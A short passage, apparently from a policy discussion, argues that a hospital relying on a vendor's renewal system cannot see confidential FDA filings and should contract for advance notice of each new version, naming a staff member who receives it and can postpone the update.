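Even a complete file would be of little use to a hospital, because the FDA would keep it confidential. A hospital that runs the renewal system would depend on the maker to pass on each notice. Its contract should require the maker to send the notice before the new version handles a request, and should name the person at the hospital who receives it and can postpone the update.
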